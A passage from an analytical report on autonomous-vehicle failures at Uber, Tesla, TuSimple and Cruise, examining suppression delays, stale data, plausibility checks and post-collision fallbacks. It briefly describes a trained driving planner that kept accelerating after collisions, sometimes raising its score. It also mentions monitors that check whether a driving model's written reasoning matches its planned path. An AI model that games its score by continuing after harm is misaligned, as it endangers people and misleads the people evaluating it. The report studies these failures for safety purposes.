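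These rules left little room for the system to brake hard in a real emergency. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the limits allowed. A second later, a stationary obstacle would be closer, and avoiding it would require even more. The system could then brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second, for example because the other road user had moved.

In Tempe, suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. The SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from Herzberg, so stopping in time would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared. That exceeded Uber's limit, but police tests showed that the SUV's brakes could average about 9 on that road. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), Templeton estimated from the preliminary figures that immediate full braking would have stopped the SUV just as it reached her. Brakes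 take a moment to reach full force, so a slow impact would have been more likely than none.

Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have achieved much less. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the SUV would have needed more than a second to reach the maximum braking allowed, and it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 31 mph.

When suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded its alert and planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have started before the crash. By then, even the maximum permitted braking, applied instantly, would have cut the impact speed by only about 2 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have made the SUV brake hard. The collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before impact, so Uber also had to change its rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash the system couldn't avoid.

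### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving, but switched off whenever Uber's ADS was in control.

Uber and Volvo gave investigators two technical reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The SUV's brake module also had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake.

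Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the SUV slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph.

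These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. NTSB also says the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the SUV's speed at the time, and could slow the SUV by at most 28 mph. An impact below 10 mph would require a larger reduction.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got better evidence from a physical test. It drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The SUV either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The factory system would therefore probably have reduced the harm, though the estimate of a 17 in 20 chance of avoiding the crash may be too high.

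Uber's reasons explain why the two systems could not run together without changes, and engineers removed both technical obstacles within nine months of the crash. But Uber's ADS did not fully replace the Volvo system that Uber disabled. It braked less hard than the SUV could, and not at all if a crash was unavoidable, whereas Volvo's system would brake to reduce the impact.

### One operator, without timely warning

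The factory system was off, so only the operator could stop the SUV while the ADS delayed its response. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording simpler. Uber said this allowed it to run more vehicles.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Video shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the work tablet just before the crash, but its data show no activity then.

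The alert came too late for anyone to act on. The safety driver looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The evidence included a night-time test in which a police officer driving the SUV at 5 mph saw a colleague standing with a bicycle 194 metres away. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green calls this test misguided and rejects the police's conclusion that a normal, attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

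The test favours early detection, because a pedestrian is easier to spot for an officer who is looking for one at walking pace than for someone travelling at 45 mph who expects an empty road. But NTSB did not rely on that distance alone. It assumed that an attentive driver might not notice Herzberg until the SUV left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. That driver would have had to begin full braking within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. Many alert drivers can react that quickly, but someone slow to recognise a dark figure would have little time to spare.

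### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each vehicle. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

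The prediction software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The system could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and braking could build up four times as fast, at 20 metres per second cubed. By the same rough calculation, braking under the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph, compared with 31 mph at the old rate of build-up.

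Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the SUV's path. According to Uber, the software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

At that distance an ordinary stop is enough, so the emergency rules would not have applied. The better estimate prevented the simulated crash, and the new braking rules are a safeguard for cases where the estimate is still wrong. But Uber ran the replay itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the software included other changes. The replay cannot show how much each change contributed, or how the software would handle a pedestrian it had not encountered before.

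Uber said false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. This is limited evidence about the original problem, because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. A vehicle can stop from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so fewer situations would count as emergencies.

### Is a delay reasonable with an attentive operator?

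The case for suppression is that an experimental system makes many mistakes, hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, and a trained operator is there to handle real emergencies. The NTSB accepted part of this argument, saying that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable. Templeton also thought leaving hard braking to the operator could be acceptable, but only under three conditions, none of which Uber met: the system had to give an audible alert, Uber had to monitor the operator's attention, and the operator could not be required to watch a screen.

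The argument also has a weakness that better alerts would only partly fix. When the system recognises an emergency as late as it did in Tempe, an attentive operator will usually have acted already. The delay therefore matters most when the operator has missed the danger, which is when the vehicle most needs to brake by itself. Uber could instead have had the vehicle brake at once and let the operator cancel false alarms. With an inattentive operator, the vehicle would then have made some needless stops, but it would still have braked for Herzberg.

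Uber had good reason to expect inattention. Research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails, shows that people are poor at this kind of supervision. Uber's own records show that it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely checked the video from the operator-facing cameras, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

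State oversight was also weak. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that this ranking contradicts the agency's own account of complacency. He argues that Uber and Herzberg both had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death than Vasquez did, and that Herzberg could have waited for the SUV to pass.

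Streaming a programme goes well beyond the lapses of attention anyone might have on a 74th lap, so Green's account probably excuses too much. But his criticism of the design is sound. Uber's safety case depended on one person paying constant attention, and the company had evidence that its operators did not always do so.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division. After the crash, NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a safety report before testing on public roads, and to check whether each report had adequate safeguards. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes such reports as voluntary and says NHTSA does not evaluate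 them.

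## Tesla and TuSimple: acting on another component's bad or outdated data

Uber's software discarded useful information about where the pedestrian had been. In two later cases, the brakes and steering worked, but the vehicle acted on wrong or outdated data that it should have rejected. In October 2021, false speed readings made some Tesla cars brake unnecessarily, and in April 2022, an old steering command sent a TuSimple truck into a concrete barrier.

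### Two chips that lost contact

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance feature that they had to supervise. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and needless emergency braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to the communication between two computer chips in the car. One of the chips can go into a low-power sleep while the car is in Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode. After the update, waking the car from this state could break the communication between the chips. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently than they should have, and could assign a negative speed to nearby vehicles. Those false speeds triggered the warnings and the braking.

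The filing does not explain how uneven running produces a negative speed, but missed video frames could cause it. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is catching up with a vehicle travelling at 15. The gap shrinks by 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. If the network skips two frames, its next result comes after 0.3 seconds and shows a gap 4.5 metres smaller. If the software still divides that change by a tenth of a second, it will calculate a closing speed of 45 metres per second. Since the car is travelling at 30, the vehicle ahead will appear to be driving towards it at 15.

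Under the braking rule from the simulated driving competition, a true closing speed of 15 metres per second at a distance of 60 metres requires no emergency braking. At the same distance, a false closing speed of 45 metres per second would trigger maximum braking, 8 metres per second squared.

Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warning and emergency braking, restored an older software version, or both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening and began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided on a recall. It first put the number of cars at 11,704, then raised it to 11,728 in December, by which time all of them had the new software. The company received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes.

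The quick response may explain the small number of reports as much as the rarity of the fault does. With emergency braking switched off, those cars had no automatic protection in a real emergency until the new version arrived. Tesla says it could reproduce the fault reliably, so a test that woke the car from sleep before driving might have caught it before release. The filing describes the repair as correcting the lost connection and mentions no new check on the speeds themselves. If something else made the networks run unevenly, the false speeds might return.

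### The truck on Interstate 10

On 6 April 2022, TuSimple, a San Diego company, was testing a self-driving truck on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. Land Line's *TuSimple truck incident leads to investor lawsuit* reports that the truck was travelling at 65 mph on a dry road in daylight. In a video of the crash, the driver reaches over to switch on the ADS, and the truck immediately jerks to the left. The truck then crossed a lane and the shoulder and hit the concrete barrier. The driver's steering limited the damage to a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit, and nobody was hurt.

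TuSimple's crash report to NHTSA says that the "uninitialized vehicle control unit rotated the steering to the left", but does not explain why the unit steered left. According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and it carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The system should have erased the command but had not.

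The two accounts are consistent. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) that the command was pending from an earlier disengagement. People then drove the truck, and the command had no effect until they tried to hand control back to the automated system.

The effect of a steering command also depends on speed. Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the radius of the turn. A curve with a radius of 100 metres produces a gentle 0.25 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second. At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, the same curve would require 8.4 metres per second squared, which would tip over most loaded trucks.

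### Who was at fault

TuSimple blamed human error. Its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, took responsibility on the company's behalf but said the crew had tried to re-engage before the computer was ready, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. He attributed the crash to a "correctable flaw".

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told The Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame only people. In their view, a driver should never be able to engage a system that is not working properly, and the truck should have rejected any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old and any turn that sharp at 65 mph. Koopman adds that nobody follows a procedure perfectly every time, so preventing a mistake this dangerous required more than a procedure.

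TuSimple's remedy supports the researchers' view. The company grounded its fleet and changed the software so that the ADS cannot engage unless it is fully functional. The crew made a mistake, but the truck swerved because of how the software handled it. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later accepted that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible.

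TuSimple said this was the first road incident for which it had been responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). Nearly all of those miles had a safety driver aboard, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. The Wall Street Journal also reported complaints from safety drivers that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off. Whether that affected this crash is unknown.

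TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, had closed its investigation without penalties. NHTSA staff joined a visit to the company's site, but NHTSA did not open its own investigation. The FMCSA had written that it wanted to determine the level of safety in TuSimple's operations, so closing the inquiry without a penalty does not settle whether the software was defective.

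TuSimple also argued that it did not have to report the crash to NHTSA, because the ADS had not been operating in the 30 seconds before the crash. It answered "Unknown" to the form's question about whether the system was engaged. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the original crash-reporting order, did not define "engaged". NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defines it to include any attempt to engage the system in those 30 seconds, even a rejected or aborted one. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) keeps this wording, so a crash like TuSimple's would now clearly count.

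### How quickly data goes out of date

A correctly formed message can still be unsafe to act on. A left-turn command looks the same whether it is new or two and a half minutes old, and an incorrect negative speed can look valid because oncoming cars have negative speeds. The receiving component needs a way to check when the sender produced the message and whether the sender is still working properly.

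The table shows how delay affects a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The last column assumes that a vehicle ahead was moving at the same speed and began braking at 6 metres per second squared just as the sensor measured the gap.

| Age of the data | Distance travelled | Error in the gap to the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.03 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 3 m |
| 10 s | 300 m | 225 m |

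When a moving vehicle relies on outdated data, its estimate of the distance to a parked vehicle is wrong by the full distance it has travelled since the data was recorded. A truck at 65 mph covers about 4.4 kilometres in two and a half minutes, so by the time TuSimple's truck executed the command, it may have been miles from the place the command was meant for.

Much shorter delays can also do harm. Engineers at Zoox tested a neural network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect road users (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025, *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*). It found 37.6 per cent of the pedestrians in the test set when the sensors were synchronised, but only 5.7 per cent when the camera images were 100 milliseconds old. It did far better with no camera data at all, finding 37.5 per cent.

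The network already received the time difference between each lidar or radar point and the camera image, but its training data had included no late images, so it had not learned what a large difference meant. Adding about one late example for every 80 normal ones raised the share of pedestrians it detected in the late images to 34.4 per cent. These figures are for one model that processes single frames, so they do not measure how well Zoox's cars detect pedestrians in service. But they show that attaching a time to data does little good unless the component receiving it can use it.

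### Timestamps, expiry and heartbeats

The usual defence against old data is to timestamp each message and have the receiver reject any that are older than a set limit. The right limit depends on the message. Fan and colleagues suggest discarding camera data that is more than about 150 milliseconds late, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers proposed a limit of about 20 milliseconds for TuSimple's commands. A controller that issues 100 commands a second would have to miss two in a row to exceed the shorter limit, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second cannot meet it.

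A strict limit turns late data into missing data, which can also stop a vehicle completing a manoeuvre. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on real vehicle-grade computers connected to a simulated road. The system completed 97 per cent of overtaking manoeuvres when it lost 1 per cent of its camera frames, 74 per cent when it lost 5 per cent, and 55 per cent when it lost 10 per cent. Over the same range, success at following another vehicle fell much less, from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent. A limit that is safe on an open motorway may therefore discard too much data during an overtaking manoeuvre.

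Expiry also fails if the timestamp is wrong, for example because a clock has drifted or the sender records when it sent the data instead of when it measured it. In simulations for *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers fed delayed but otherwise valid lidar data to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The system lost track of the car's position, and the car drifted out of its lane or hit kerbs and roadside objects.

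Another defence is the heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the signal stops, the receiver stops relying on the component. The messaging method that He and Shi developed combines heartbeats with sequence numbers, which reveal missing or repeated messages, and an optional checksum, which reveals corrupted ones. An old message can still pass the checksum because its contents haven't changed.

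Heartbeats don't detect components that are running but producing bad results. The testing tool in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), built for a self-driving racing car, can create this kind of fault by freezing one value, such as a speed, for a chosen number of messages while the messages keep arriving. If their timestamps and sequence numbers keep advancing, none of the checks described so far will detect the fault.

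Better scheduling can prevent some delays. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) measured the time from lidar reading to collision estimate in a simulated version of Autoware, where the implied deadline is 100 milliseconds. The standard scheduler met the deadline, and a modified one kept the worst case under 25 milliseconds. This test is much easier than one on a complete vehicle, where He and Shi found far longer delays. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, list early detection of missed deadlines among the timing methods that driving systems need. If the software detects partway through that a result will be late, it has more time to start a fallback.

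### Checking whether the data makes sense

Plausibility checks compare a value with what is physically possible. In the worked example for Tesla, the vehicle ahead appears to go from 15 metres per second forwards to 15 backwards in 0.3 seconds, which is about ten times the acceleration of free fall. A check on the change in speed would reject the new value. A simpler rule against negative speeds would too, but it would also reject real oncoming cars.

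Such checks cause faults themselves when they are set too tightly. The sensor faults listed in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) include filters that discard valid detections and processing delays that make a radar report an outdated list of objects.

Plausibility checks also miss errors that are physically reasonable. In 2023, Cruise's collision detector made such an error when it misjudged how a car had struck a pedestrian. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes highway simulations in which deliberately faulty high-level commands caused planning faults that conventional vehicle-level safety checks did not detect. For example, a command to stay in the left lane may be safe at that moment but make the car miss its exit. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before accepting it improved the results,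 but only with an effective fallback for the commands it rejected.

Comparing two independent channels can catch errors that look plausible, as long as the channels do not fail for the same reason. The comparison has to account for when each measurement was taken. If two accurate sensors on a car approaching a parked vehicle at 30 metres per second measure the distance a tenth of a second apart, their readings will differ by three metres.

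Disagreement can also occur inside a single model. Some newer driving models plan a path for the car and also write out their reasoning in words, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether the two match. Human reviewers found a mismatch in 7 of 9 unsafe paths, but also in 19 of 91 safe ones. A car that braked at every mismatch would be braking for a safe path almost three times out of four, though nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate. The best automated monitor detected mismatches with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of mismatches it found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

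### What would have stopped each fault

A reset before engagement erases old commands, confirms that every component is ready and checks that the new steering command is close to the wheel's current position. It cannot catch a fault that begins later. Resetting too much also loses information, as happened in Uber's tracking software.

The entries for Tesla are less certain, because its filing gives less detail about the fault.

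| Defence | Tesla | TuSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and expiry | Possibly, if the speed calculation used the true time between frames | Yes, if a component that was fully running made the check |
| Heartbeat | Probably for a complete loss of contact, less surely for occasional missed frames | Only if the steering required a signal from a fully started computer |
| Plausibility check | Probably, with a limit on sudden changes in speed | Yes, with a limit on steering at high speed |
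| Redundant channels | Probably, if the second speed estimate did not rely on the same chip | Probably, since a second planner would have kept the truck in its lane |
| Clean reset | Yes, if it tested the link between the chips after waking | Yes |

TuSimple's command was so old, and so unsuitable for the truck's speed, that any of several simple checks could have stopped it. The safest place for a limit on age or steering angle is the last component before the steering motor, because a control unit that has not started properly may not run its own checks.

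Rejecting the data would also have been easy in both cases because a person was already in charge. The truck's automated system could have stayed disengaged and left the driver steering, and a Tesla could have ignored the false speed while its driver watched the road. But a driverless truck that rejects a steering command at 65 mph still has to steer, so it needs a safe alternative command.

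## Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Once stopped, it could have stayed there, so it did not need a safe alternative command as a truck travelling at highway speed would. It moved because its software misjudged the collision and selected a fallback suited to a minor one.

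Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Phil Koopman, who also analysed the TuSimple crash, accepts the basic facts in the two documents but assumes they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

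### The collision, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. Both pulled away when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

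The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
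| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion | – |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheel speeds and begins to stop the car | – |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with its left rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

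She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car ended the manoeuvre early because its software misinterpreted a difference in wheel speeds. One wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, but according to *cruise report*, a set of notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without this second mistake, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

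### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before this impact, the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. As a result, it selected an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

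By then the software had also lost track of the pedestrian. It had tracked her for about 36 seconds, but the tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her and never recovered. The left side camera could still see her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them, so it had no record of a person under the car that could have overridden the decision to move.

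Exponent found that the software's failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user. The car therefore pulled over even though the software was already treating the collision as one that might have involved a person. A correct label would not have prevented this, because the software also needed data on where she was.

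The last error was in Cruise's map, which mislabelled the edge of the car's lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have met the requirement for where to stop, but because of the map error the software determined that it had to go further. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor but "not a leading cause". That seems fair, even though a correct map would probably have kept the car still that night. If the car had been in the Nissan's lane, misclassifying the collision as a side impact would have sent it towards the kerb even with a correct map.

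### The rule behind the response

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software based its response on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its perceived severity. Exponent adds that the software classified objects as either motor vehicles or vulnerable road users, and assigned each impact to the front, rear, left or right of the car. The software ranked severity by the likelihood of injury.

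Cruise blacked out the details of how these factors combined, but the crash reveals part of the rule. The car was meant to stop and stay where it was after a frontal impact with a vulnerable road user, but to pull over after a side impact with one, at least at the severity the software estimated that night.

The rule works well for a minor side scrape in slow traffic. If another car brushes the taxi's door, everyone involved is inside a vehicle, and pulling over clears the lane. A human driver would normally do the same. The location of the impact is a rough guide here to whether anyone is in the car's path, since something that hits the side usually ends up beside the car. But a cyclist who hits the same door may fall in front of the rear wheel, and the car could then run over them as it pulls over.

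The rule is right for a frontal impact with a pedestrian, because the person may be under the car. But it depends on the software getting the location right. Position estimates are least reliable just after a collision, when the rule applies, because the collision throws people about, leaves them lying low on the road and brings them too close for some sensors to detect.

As a precaution, Cruise's system assumed that an unidentified object might be a person. Exponent describes no similar precaution for when the location of an impact was uncertain. If the system can only classify an impact as front, rear, left or right, an uncertain classification of "left" leads to the same manoeuvre as a certain one. The car pulled over on 2 October because of an uncertain classification, based on a brief view of one leg.

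### The case for pulling over

A car that stays stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block people who urgently need to get past. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis kept making unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away. The survey shows that stopping in a lane can do serious harm, but not how often it does, because it doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble.

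Another argument for pulling over is that draggings are rare. Cruise estimated that the fault in its system could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Minor contacts are far more common, so a fleet that stopped in place after each one would block many lanes for every dragging it prevented.

The lower-risk end of that estimate looks optimistic, though a single crash cannot settle the rate. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If the true rate were one such collision in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would be about 39 per cent. At one in 100 million, it would be about 5 per cent.

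### Koopman's criticism

The pull-over was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that this name overstates the safety achieved, because the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over reduces the danger from passing traffic, but after a collision the main danger may be the car's own wheels, and any movement makes it worse. Koopman therefore argues that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known for certain, including anyone who might be underneath.

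Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, want a person to compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving, using a "health check" to find out whether the original problem has gone. The Cruise crash shows that such a check would have to cover more than the car's own equipment. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a check limited to that equipment might well have cleared the car to drive.

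Kröger and Brettin also cite an international standard under which a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition may resume operation only after human interaction. Even that rule might not have kept the Cruise car stopped, because its software treated the first stop as a pause on the way to a minimal risk condition at the kerb.

Koopman's remedy is for the car to wait for remote assistance before moving. The delay would have been short, since Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, roughly three seconds after the car first stopped. By then the car was already pulling over. One assistant later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, which suggests that a person would have kept the car still. Human review can fail too, as it did when Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor for almost two hours.

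In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman speculates that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the city had criticised its cars for blocking lanes. Exponent says only that the manoeuvre was meant to get the car away from active traffic.

Koopman also questions why the car hit the pedestrian at all. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would only just have avoided her. No real system reacts instantly, so at that speed some contact was probably unavoidable. Koopman's stronger point is that the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car accelerated because its software predicted that she would be clear in time.

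A rough calculation from Exponent's figures supports him. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, instead of 6.5, with just over two seconds to stop. Even with the same half-second delay before braking, it could have stopped in about 7 metres by braking firmly at 5 metres per second squared.

Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. Cruise staff called the sequence that followed an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a struck pedestrian landing in the next lane is quite foreseeable. A car can also slow down for a possible collision without predicting where the person will land.

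### What to do when the type of impact is uncertain

The choice between staying and pulling over depends on how likely it is that someone is in the way and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car or against its wheels, H the harm of driving on in that case, and B the harm of staying in the lane. Leaving aside the other risks of moving, the car should pull over only if:

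p × H < B

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only if p is below 0.1 per cent. A scrape between two cars with nobody on foot nearby could meet that test, but a frontal impact with a pedestrian would fall far short. An unexplained jolt would also fail if one in a hundred left a person near the wheels.

The values are illustrative, but they show why software should not simply act on the most likely type of impact. If it calculates a 95 per cent probability of a harmless side scrape, and one in ten of the remaining cases involves a trapped person, p is 0.5 per cent, five times the limit.

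The limit also depends on the road. On a motorway, a stationary car could cause a high-speed crash that kills its passengers and anyone lying underneath. If H is only ten times B there, the limit rises to 10 per cent, and pulling over may be the better choice after an uncertain impact.

On a city street, the default should be to stay still, switch on the hazard lights and call remote assistance. The car can still pull over a minute later if the assistant sees that the way is clear, but nobody can undo the harm of dragging a person. The harm from blocked lanes is a good reason to have assistants who answer quickly, but it does not justify moving after a twentieth of a second.

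Regulators have begun to address what happens after a collision. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires a vehicle to come to a standstill after a detectable collision. The regulation did not apply in San Francisco, and the Cruise car did come to a standstill, so a rule that requires a vehicle to stop should also require it to stay stopped. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal on how to interpret their post-collision requirements. It would allow an exception when the vehicle needs to move before anyone can verify the state of its ADS, and would clarify that a road safety agent may drive it manually, which would let someone who can see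 the scene control the move.

Developers also have to specify the default deliberately, because a system that learns from ordinary driving may have no collisions in its training data. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner trained only on examples of successful driving. In simulation, the planner often kept accelerating after a collision and hit something else. This sometimes improved its overall score, because the car could then leave the scene and resume its route.

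### The recall, and a similar fault at Zoox

Cruise filed recall 23E-086 on 2 November 2023. The recall covered 950 driverless systems with software released over the previous two years. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company had already installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service.

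In the filing, Cruise describes the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem. Engineers may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurs, changed the response to side impacts, or both. If they improved only the estimate, a car could still pull over after correctly identifying a side impact with a cyclist. Cruise did not mention the map error in the filing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had not disclosed the pull-over when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video without pointing out the dragging, but that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

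Zoox had a related problem nineteen months after the Cruise crash. On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit an empty, stationary Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The taxi then started to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

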